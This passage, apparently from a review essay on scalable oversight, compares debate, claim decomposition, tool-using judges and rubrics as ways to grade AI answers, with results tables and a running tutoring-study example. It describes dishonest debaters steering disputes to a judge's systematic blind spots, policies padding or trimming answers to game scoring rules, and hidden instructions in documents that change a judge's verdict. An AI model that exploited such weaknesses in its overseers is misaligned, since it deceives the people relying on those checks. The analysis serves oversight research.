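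The guarantee depends on a stability condition because the same arithmetic can also work against a sound argument. An estimator can give 99.9% to every step of a sound 1,000-step argument, and the honest prover may be unable to show efficiently that each should be 100%. To win, the prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. A conclusion that needs 60 of 100 independent measurements to be right is stable in this sense, but one that needs every step in a long chain to be right is not.

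It isn't clear how many expert arguments meet the condition. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim at the end of the chain to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to ask, and arguments that require it are not stable. With the two replies, debate is sound for some long arguments, but the developer still has to find out whether the argument for a given treatment or research plan is one of them.

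### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

All of these protocols rely on the judge for the final step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle that returns yes or no to any question in the protocol. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat these judgements as defining what is correct. Under that assumption the judge cannot be wrong, so the analyses leave out the mistakes that a judge who doesn't know statistics might make.

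Suppose the policy now outputs a sound plan, which assigns pupils at random and compares the two groups directly. An opponent objects that the plan doesn't account for how well the pupils were doing before the programme. If the tutored group started 10 points ahead, the opponent argues, the plan would measure a gain of 17 points when the programme added only 7. The arithmetic is correct, and the objection seems as convincing as the one about study hours.

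The objection fails because chance decided who joined the programme. With 200 pupils in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points in their earlier marks, random assignment would typically leave a gap of about 1.5 points and almost never one of 10. Adjusting for earlier marks could make the estimate more precise, but the plan is valid without it. A judge that checks only the subtraction will side with the opponent in both debates. To tell the two debates apart, it must ask whether the opponent's starting assumption is plausible. An able defender could suggest that the judge write last year's marks on slips of paper, shuffle them, deal them into two piles and compare the averages. If the defender doesn't think of this, or the judge doesn't see why it matters, the sound plan loses. The policy then learns to add adjustments, perhaps including the one for hours of study.

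A debater's style can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 369 human judges. Rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

A common answer to worries about manipulation is that the other debater will expose it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher in the field says that debate has to rely on this, along with rules of good faith that the opponent helps to enforce. This works when the judge can recognise a trick once someone names it, but not when the judge firmly holds a false belief. Irving and colleagues raised this case in 2018, asking whether any argument could persuade the judge to reject a false opening statement that the judge already believed.

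More rounds don't necessarily help, since each check gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues study a person questioning a single model, where one failed check rejects the claim. There, a judge who carries out each check correctly 95% of the time might accept a true claim only about 60% of the time after ten independent checks (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Using more, smaller checks is worthwhile only if each one is easy enough to offset the added chances of error.

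Random errors by the judge matter less than systematic ones, because repeating a judgement or taking a vote averages them out. Researchers call it judge hacking when debaters exploit systematic errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in a 2026 paper that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. They also argued that the judge's reliability on the worst claims a debater can steer towards matters more than its average reliability. Debate is efficient because it narrows the dispute, but this also lets a dishonest debater choose where the dispute ends. If a judge errs on one question in a thousand and a debater can always bring the dispute to that question, the judge will be wrong every time.

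*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, sketches a protocol for cases where the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and no one knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may overturn the judge's answers on any set of questions up to a fraction ε of the total. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if her argument holds up whichever set Bob picks, so it must withstand even the worst errors the judge could be making.

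The difficulty is deciding what "the total" refers to. A judge who is rarely wrong on the questions people normally ask may often be wrong on the strange ones that trained debaters settle on. Developers can see which questions those are by watching the debaters, but they still need to know how often the judge gets them wrong. When a commenter asked how anyone could measure that without knowing the right answers, the reply was to give some of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Another commenter suggested that the protocol might be too strict, because all the judgements that bear on one narrow question could fit within ε, and Bob could then overturn every one of them and defeat a true claim.

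Voudouris and colleagues favour juries if the jurors differ. A majority vote corrects an error only if most jurors don't share it, and Carro and colleagues found that panels of copies of one model preserved the majority's mistake, and that larger panels did no better. Five jurors untrained in statistics may all accept the objection about earlier marks, and if a statistician replaced one of them, the objection would still win by four votes to one.

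## The case for breaking an answer into claims that can be checked

Decomposition is meant to cover everything in an answer, whereas a rubric covers the points its writer thought of and a debate covers the points the debaters raise. Its advocates argue that a judge who can't assess a whole answer may still be able to assess its parts, so a model should split the answer until the judge can check each one. For example, someone who couldn't grade a medical summary can often tell whether one of its sentences matches the source it cites.

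The idea comes partly from iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with harder questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this scheme, like debate, assumes that one person can judge each subtask correctly. Where that assumption fails, they think splitting the task can still help if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this holds for difficult research.

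The other root is fact-checking. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions suit short biographies better than treatment recommendations, in which one claim may give the dose and another the year the drug came on the market.

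### From an answer to a list of claims

Take an invented passage: "The tutoring programme started in 2019. It is a wonderful idea, and it raised exam scores by 7 points because pupils studied more." Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe how a model would process the second sentence. It drops "a wonderful idea", which no evidence could settle, and replaces "it" with "the tutoring programme", so that each claim makes sense alone. It notes that "because" links two statements, then writes the claims:

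- The tutoring programme raised exam scores by 7 points.
- The tutoring programme raised exam scores because pupils studied more.

A search then finds evidence for each claim, a checker labels the claim as supported or not supported, and a rule combines the labels into a verdict.

Splitting text into claims carelessly can change its meaning, but this seems to be a minor problem for ordinary prose. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 splits. The reviewers found faults in 11, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

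Like claim extraction, a rubric replaces one large judgement with many small ones, but it divides the standard rather than the answer. The tutoring rubric requires a sample size, so a judge using it will notice if the plan leaves it out. A list of the plan's claims can't reveal an omission, but it will include any false claims that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. *VERDI* (2026) combines the two methods. The judge takes one criterion, such as whether the attributions are accurate, extracts the relevant claims from the answer and checks each against the source before marking the criterion.

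### What the combining rule rewards

FActScore's rule is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. A model can raise this share by making only a few safe claims, so some evaluations also measure recall, which *FactCorrector* (2026) defines as follows:

recall up to K = the smaller of (supported claims ÷ K) and 1

K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × share × recall ÷ (share + recall). A stricter rule passes an answer only if every claim holds. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with K set to 10.

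| Answer | Share supported | Recall up to 10 | F1 | Every claim must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, one of them a dangerous dose | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | fail |
| The same, plus 20 true but trivial claims | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | fail |
| 3 true claims | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | pass |

Padding raises the dangerous answer's score under every rule except the strict one. *CREDENCE* (2026) applies the strict rule to compound claims, so one refuted part refutes the whole claim. If a checker instead judges a three-part claim in one pass, strong evidence for two parts can outweigh the evidence against the third. However, the strict rule also gives the policy an incentive to write as little as possible.

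For long answers, Magomere and colleagues compromise by taking the harmonic mean of the checker's probabilities, which low values pull down sharply, and passing the answer if the result exceeds 0.5. Suppose the checker gives 29 claims a 95% chance of being true and the dangerous dose a 2% chance. The ordinary average is 0.92, but the harmonic mean is 0.37, so the answer fails. If the checker gives the dose a 10% chance, the harmonic mean is 0.74 and the answer passes. With 30 claims, this rule catches a single false claim only when the checker is almost certain it is false.

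### How small errors add up

The strict rule requires a very accurate checker. If an answer makes 30 true claims and the checker judges each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance that all 30 pass is 0.95^30, or about 21%. For a correct answer to pass 90% of the time, the checker would have to be right on 99.65% of claims. An answer with only 5 true claims would pass 77% of the time with the 95% checker, so the policy could greatly increase its chance of passing by leaving out true claims.

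The rule does stop wrong answers, since an answer with one false claim among its 30 passes about 1% of the time. But J, the gap between the pass rates of right and wrong answers, is only about 0.2, compared with 0.6 for a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. This arithmetic holds only if the checker's mistakes are independent. If they cluster in certain answers, for example because a source is missing, more of the other correct answers will pass.

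Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what is lost by requiring every claim in an answer to hold. They scored each claim by how closely it matched retrieved documents relevant to the question, then deleted claims that scored below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 95% of answers should contain no unsupported claims.

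Across six combinations of model and dataset, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers met this standard, up from 56–76% without deletions. But only 4–31% of the claims remained, and about half to nine-tenths of the answers were left empty, which counted as meeting the standard. In the worst case, fewer than one answer in ten kept any claims, and 28% of those still contained an unsupported claim. Similarity to a document is a crude test of truth, so a better checker should be able to keep more claims.

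### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Splitting an answer into claims often doesn't make checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that it made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions strayed from the fact being checked. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

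Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 compound claims from Twitter rumours into parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged the whole claims under different conditions.

| What the model had | F1 score |
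|---|---|
| The whole claim and its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, and only the matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Parts with the matching evidence but no labels | 0.549 |

Akhter and colleagues emphasise the value of matching evidence to each part, but the last row seems less encouraging for a weak judge. Splitting helped when somebody had already judged the parts correctly. Without those labels, the model did slightly worse than with the unsplit claim. On a larger collection covering many subjects, with neither labels nor matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

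Training can produce better splits. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,464 claims to write questions about a claim, answer them from supplied evidence and give a verdict. One reward tests each question by removing its answer. A question earns the most if the removal changes a judge model's verdict from right to wrong, and loses points if it changes the verdict from wrong to right. Roy Dipta and colleagues chose this test because the judge gave almost every question about 0.9 out of 1 when they asked it directly to rate relevance.

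| Method, using the same 7B model | Accuracy on nine familiar datasets | Accuracy on two unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Best of eight earlier splitting methods | 81.9% | 67.0% |
| DecomposeRL | 86.3% | 69.8% |

All eight earlier methods did worse on the familiar datasets than asking the model for a verdict. DecomposeRL did better, but the comparison included no rival model trained on the same claims to give a verdict directly, so training may explain part of the gain. The choice of questions seems to matter for unfamiliar material, since dropping the removal test lowered performance by 4.8 points there and by 0.1 on the familiar datasets.

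Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write claims of a size that suits a particular checker. They rewarded the model based on whether the checker reached the right verdict and whether the claims met a quality checklist. Across six tests, the trained model wrote an average of about 8 claims per text, and training raised the average F1 score from 69.17 to 71.75 out of 100.

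Finer and coarser splits both did worse. FActScore's method produced about 23 claims per text, including trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and scored 65.51. A method that usually left the text in one or two pieces scored 65.91. On long chatbot answers, the coarser method caught only 8% of the answers with unsupported claims, compared with 50% for the trained model's splits. The right size also depends on the checker. When Magomere and colleagues substituted a different checker, scores fell on most of the tests.

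### Errors that lie between claims

Even a perfect checker of single claims can pass a bad answer. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who has never played chess and truthfully says "I have never lost a game of chess." *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

The tutoring plan has the same problem. A model might extract these claims from it:

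- The plan assigns pupils to the programme at random.
- Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average.
- Pupils who study longer tend to score higher.
- Adjusting for hours of study compares pupils who studied equally long.

All four are true, so the flawed plan passes under any of the rules. The mistake is using the fourth step on a programme that changes how long pupils study, and no single claim contains it. If the plan also states that the adjusted comparison will show the programme's full effect, that claim is false, but the judge has to understand the whole design to reject it, which splitting was supposed to make easier.

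An advocate can reply that the list should include the plan's inferences and assumptions. One assumption is that the programme doesn't change how long pupils study, and a judge who knows no statistics could reject this after seeing the homework the programme sets. However, the plan never mentions this assumption, so whoever writes the list has to know that the adjustment depends on it. Standard extraction also discourages such additions. Magomere and colleagues require every claim to follow from the original sentence, and their checklist penalises ungrounded additions. Adding hidden assumptions therefore requires the extractor, rather than the judge, to have the expertise. A stronger model could do the extracting, but the judge couldn't tell whether it had left out the assumption that matters.

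The reply can be tested in mathematics, because a proof's assumptions are easier to make explicit. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite proofs as blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checked whether each argument established its conclusion, taking the results of earlier blocks as given.

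In one proof, an earlier block showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later block treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The block check caught this mistake, which a checker would miss if it looked only at whether the earlier result was true.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested the block method on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. It found more errors than a judge reading the papers whole, and raised fewer false alarms. On competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the errors, but the block method again raised fewer false alarms.

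Another way to catch errors between parts is to give the checker the whole answer. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) deliberately used models too weak to solve the problems reliably. A model looked for errors in the complete solution, then in its halves and quarters, always with the full text available. The model then checked each suspected error 16 times to see whether it was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

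The second check is needed because false alarms accumulate too. When Nie and colleagues had a model judge each solution 16 times and rejected any solution that drew a single objection, they lost more than 10% of the valid solutions on two of their three benchmarks. With the second check and at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, one of the weak models rejected 70.4% of the invalid competition proofs, compared with 38.4% when it voted on whole solutions. On research-level proofs the figures were 58.0% and 35.9%, so about two in five invalid proofs still passed even with the second check. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested on, which inflates the results for both methods.

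Outside mathematics, parts can also depend on each other in ways that a judge can't see by checking each part separately. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI model is safe. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. A judge could assess every paper correctly, including its uncertainty, and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Comparing the papers two at a time might not expose the problem either, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two are correlated.

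## The case for giving the judge tools

Splitting an answer into claims gives the judge smaller questions but no new information. Advocates of tools argue that missing information is often the main problem. The judge may lack a fact, make arithmetic errors or have no access to the file that the answer describes. A search engine, a code interpreter or access to the file can fix these problems without a debate opponent.

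*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a model that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

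Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. On one benchmark, the highest score without the source documents was 58.7%, and the lowest score with them was 77.5%.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found a similar effect with AI agents that look up results and place orders in simulated patient records. Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct runs. Some errors, such as skipping a laboratory test that should have preceded an order, left the agent's final answer unchanged. In these cases, six judges that saw only the final answer flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct ones. When the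 judges saw the full record of each run, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than the correct originals.

A majority vote of these judges caught 87% of the planted errors. Adding a simple program that checked each run against the patient records raised this to 97%. But evidence helps only if the judge acts on it. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had noted that a reported value contradicted the record and passed the run anyway.

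### What tools do for a judge

In these experiments, the researchers chose the evidence and gave it to the judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence themselves. Such a judge picks a check, uses the result to decide what to do next and eventually gives a verdict.

The survey describes four ways tools help a judge. They can add knowledge, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. They can search a long log or enlarge part of an image, so that the judge can cite a specific detail. They can test whether something is correct by running it, and the same test can serve as an external validator that settles a critic's objection. Finally, they can let the judge interact with what it is evaluating and base its verdict on a trace of those interactions, for example by clicking through an app to see whether the buttons work.

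Judges also differ in how they choose tools. Some follow a fixed rule, such as running code whenever the answer contains any. Others search only when their evidence seems insufficient, or use one result to choose the next check, and the most active ones design new tests.

You et al. compared five of these judges with text-only judges on three standard benchmarks and found no uniform advantage. On RM-Bench, only TIR-Judge clearly beat the text-only judges. On JudgeBench, it scored 66.7%, slightly below the best text-only judge at 67.7%. These benchmarks mostly ask which of two finished answers is better, so they only partly measure how well a judge finds missing evidence.

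### Training a judge to run code

Most tool-using judges are ordinary models given instructions for using the tools. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to use Python. It writes some reasoning, then a short program, reads the program's output and continues until it reaches a verdict.

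Xu and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 26,000 sets of better and worse answers. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, instruction following, general helpfulness and safety. For each verdict, the judge received this reward:

reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

"Correct" is 1 if the judge prefers the right answer and 0 otherwise. "Clean" is 1 if the verdict has the required format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict with broken code gets a reward of only 0.1. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, the judge gets the full reward only if it uses no tools.

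Xu and colleagues first trained one version of TIR-Judge on examples from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the other, TIR-Judge-Zero, without such examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, it attempted each training prompt four times. They kept one correct, error-free attempt per prompt, favouring short ones, then fine-tuned the original model on these attempts and ran reinforcement learning again. TIR-Judge-Zero performed about as well as the version trained on Gemini's examples.

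In one test case, the task was to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, tried to count by reading. It found 23 Os in response A and 20 in response B, yet chose B because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge-Zero wrote a program that counted 58 and 60, also found lower-case letters in B, and correctly chose A.

The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter judges picked the better of two answers.

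| Type of question | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code, no extra training | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

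Giving the untrained model a code interpreter made almost no difference on average and lowered its accuracy on three of the five tests. Training added 10 points, but mostly on questions that a program can settle. On advanced science, the test closest to expert work, the gain was 1.2 points. The 4-billion-parameter version improved much more there, from 35.0% to 61.7%, but it had started well below the 50% expected from guessing.

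Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off, to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training. The judge with the tool did better on reasoning and instruction following, and slightly worse on chat and safety.

TIR-Judge is good evidence that a small model can learn when to run code. But its training reward depends on knowing which answer is better. Known solutions or checking programs determined this for much of the mathematics and instruction following. To train a judge the same way on treatment recommendations, a developer would first need reliable verdicts on them, and does not have these.

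### Search on harder questions

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search as well as code execution. A model first decides which tools suit the answers. The fact-checking tool splits each answer into atomic claims and searches for evidence on each one. The judge is then given all the results and compares the answers.

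On pairs of long factual answers, one of them with planted errors, search raised a GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt. A more detailed prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, achieved most of that gain without tools. Accuracy with this prompt was 78% without search and 80% with it.

Code execution made a larger difference on hard programming problems, where it raised the accuracy of the judge with the detailed prompt from 38% to 72%. Without tools, every judge did worse than guessing because it tended to prefer GPT-4's faulty programs to correct solutions. Tools gave mixed results in mathematics, and on one set of hard problems, a judge with only the detailed prompt was more accurate than every judge with tools. On simple programming tasks, where the stronger judges were already over 97% accurate, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%.

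These tasks are still easier than checking research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written reports on their own fields. The specialists got only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which they reviewed evidence from increasingly capable search agents and could revise their verdicts. Some of that gain may come from rechecking the same claims, but the result suggests that even experts benefit from seeing the evidence.

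How the judge searches also matters. Huang and colleagues built an agent that finds documents, summarises them, asks follow-up questions about each one and searches again if it still lacks evidence. On their benchmark, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, which relies on short search excerpts and is the basis for Findeis and colleagues' fact-checker. The comparison may somewhat overstate the new agent's advantage, because search agents also proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels.

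### The judge has to know what to ask

A short simulation would expose the flaw in the tutoring plan. Suppose the judge writes a program that invents 10,000 pupils, assigns half of them to the programme at random and generates their exam scores from the earlier figures. The program then estimates the programme's effect with and without the adjustment for hours. Apart from small chance variations, it would print these results:

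| What the judge assumes | True effect | Plain comparison | Adjusted for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme adds 2 hours of study | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| The same, and motivation raises both study and scores | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| The programme doesn't affect study | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, each unit of motivation adds an hour of study and another 2 points directly, and motivation explains half of the variation in study hours within each group. The adjustment then makes a helpful programme look harmful. A judge who had never studied statistics could see from either of the first two rows that the plan was flawed.

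But a judge that doesn't suspect the adjustment has no reason to run the simulation. If it runs one anyway, it may assume that the programme doesn't change study hours, as in the third row. Both methods then give the right answer, and the adjusted estimate varies less between runs, so the simulation seems to support the plan. The code is correct in all three cases, which differ only in an assumption that the judge has to supply.

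Search has the same weakness, because the results depend on the judge's query. If the judge searches for whether randomised studies should adjust for other variables, it will find sound advice to adjust for those measured before the treatment, such as last year's marks. It has to search for variables that the treatment changes to find the warning against adjusting for them.

A judge with tools must still decide what to check, and that decision can require the expertise it lacks. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of their judge's mistakes and found that it had chosen the wrong tool in nine. In some of these, it checked facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

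An opponent could supply the missing question, and could have tools of its own. Experimenters usually give debaters an advantage over the judge through greater expertise, a larger model or private access to a text. Carro and colleagues list tools as another option, which Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tried with 100 school mathematics problems. Some of their debaters had a calculator, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, never did. They scored each protocol by how much it favours honesty, which by their formula comes to:

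agent score difference = 2 × (p_true − p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer when a model argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when a model argues for it. The judge scored 1.24 on its own, 1.37–1.42 with debate, and 0.28–0.37 with consultancy.

Debate therefore helped a little, and an unopposed advocate did a lot of harm. The experiment is less informative about tools. Because debaters with calculators would rarely make arithmetic errors, Sudhir and colleagues asked for wrong answers with conceptual mistakes, which a calculator could do little to expose. They also didn't test a judge with a calculator, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tool could replace the opponent.

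### When the source is incomplete or wrong

A judge can look up the right thing and still get wrong information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges check whether the internet standards cited in answers were still in force. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the cited document and a newer one. In some conditions, they also saw a line from a record of replacements from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. As a result, the record wrongly listed the old document as in force for 24 outdated citations.

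| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the extra source. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, along with some false alarms. But whoever gives the warning has to know that the record is incomplete.

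Irrelevant material can also mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Even a relevant source may be outdated or disputed, so Huang and colleagues argue that a judge should check claims against the wider literature as well as the works an answer cites.

Outside evidence can reduce a judge's errors on correct answers while increasing its errors on wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a grader that consults Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the reference. It searches using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. On average, correct answers fell 0.082 short of full marks, compared with 0.198 under a yes-or-no judge that saw only reference answers. But wrong answers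 received an average score of 0.073, up from 0.027.

If we treat average scores as pass rates, J rises from 0.775 to 0.845. The new grader would then be the better training signal if its errors were random. But if the extra false passes shared a pattern, such as a common misconception that the retrieved passages don't correct, the policy could learn to exploit it.

### Questions no tool can settle, and the cost of the rest

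No search or program can establish whether an essay is moving, a negotiating strategy is wise or a new curriculum will still benefit pupils in ten years. A judge can look up the results of similar strategies, but it must still decide how similar they are. The research on tools has largely avoided such questions. Findeis and colleagues mainly used pairs of answers on which experts agree, and Xu and colleagues rewarded their judge for not using its tools on general helpfulness prompts.

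Tools also make each verdict take more computation. Rubric grading can take 120 verdicts per training prompt, and if each used the three tool calls that TIR-Judge allows, one prompt would need 360 calls. Answers to the same question can share some of this work. Feng and colleagues wrote one evidence note per question and used it for every answer. A judge may also need only a small part of a source. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the text kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

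Running code needn't slow a judge down. TIR-Judge took no longer than comparable text-only judges, because its training favoured short attempts with few tool calls. Reading whole documents for every claim is harder to speed up, and You et al. warn that delays from such checks limit their use in reinforcement learning. They also warn that a web page or file the judge opens may contain hidden instructions to change its verdict.

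## Does a written rubric supply the expertise a judge lacks?

A judge with tools still has to know what to check. Advocates of rubrics would leave that to the expert who writes the criteria. If this works, a cheap judge should give the same scores as an expensive one, as Lin (2026) found in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from physics to Chinese composition. A frontier model had extracted a rubric for each question from the published exam papers. Lin uses "rubric" for both the scoring criteria and the official answer, wherever the examining board published them. The six judges were two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Each judge also answered the questions itself. Lin added a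 sheet of official answers and a blank sheet, and each judge graded all eight sheets three times, which produced 3,456 verdicts.

Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 0.2% for differences between the judges. More effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's own exam score from 0.79 to 0.93 of full marks, but it changed judges' marks by less than 0.01. Frontier-tier judges gave nearly the same scores as cheap ones.

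Lin measures the judges' consistency with the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability:

reliability = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between judges + leftover variance)

A reliability of 1 means that it makes no difference who grades. The six cheap judges reached 0.922. Reliability depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how much the judges disagree. If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.22 and the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, reliability is 0.22² ÷ (0.22² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If the same judges grade answers of nearly equal quality, with a standard deviation of 0.045, reliability drops to 0.45, although the judges disagree no more than before.

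### The answer key held the expertise

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six judges grade the same answers again.

| What the judge had | Reliability | Rise in average score | Gap between answers, relative to the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

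The last column gives the median for the five questions whose answers clearly differed in quality. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and more generous, and now the judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the original scores.

Without the full rubric, how well the judges separated good answers from bad ones depended on whether they could work out the answer themselves. On one mathematics question and one civics question, they did as well as they had with it. On questions they could judge only by checking an answer against the key, the gaps between good and bad answers shrank to about a third of their former size.

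Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because Lin never tested the criteria without the official answer. Some criteria contain the answer themselves, such as "about 150 mEq" in the bicarbonate rubric. These might have worked as well as the official answer, but they too had to be written by someone who knew it.

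That limits how far the result extends. Of Lin's 24 questions, 16 came with an official answer, but nobody has an answer key for judging whether a new research plan is sound. The closest cases in the ablation are three essay questions with detailed criteria but no official answer. The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether or not the judges had the criteria. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin had no human graders, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

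The lack of human graders matters for the main result too, since judges can agree and all be wrong. Lin guarded against this with the two constructed sheets. The blank one scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 0.99. But a judge could pass both tests and still miss an error like the one in the tutoring plan. The judges also knew much of the material, since the same models had earned most of the marks as candidates. The experiment shows that a rubric with a key makes capable judges interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence about judges that could not have answered the questions.

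### Agreement with lawyers and financiers

*PRBench* provides the human comparison that Lin lacks. For 101 legal and financial tasks, two experts and several model judges marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The experts' agreement with each other serves as the standard for the model judges.

The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

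kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

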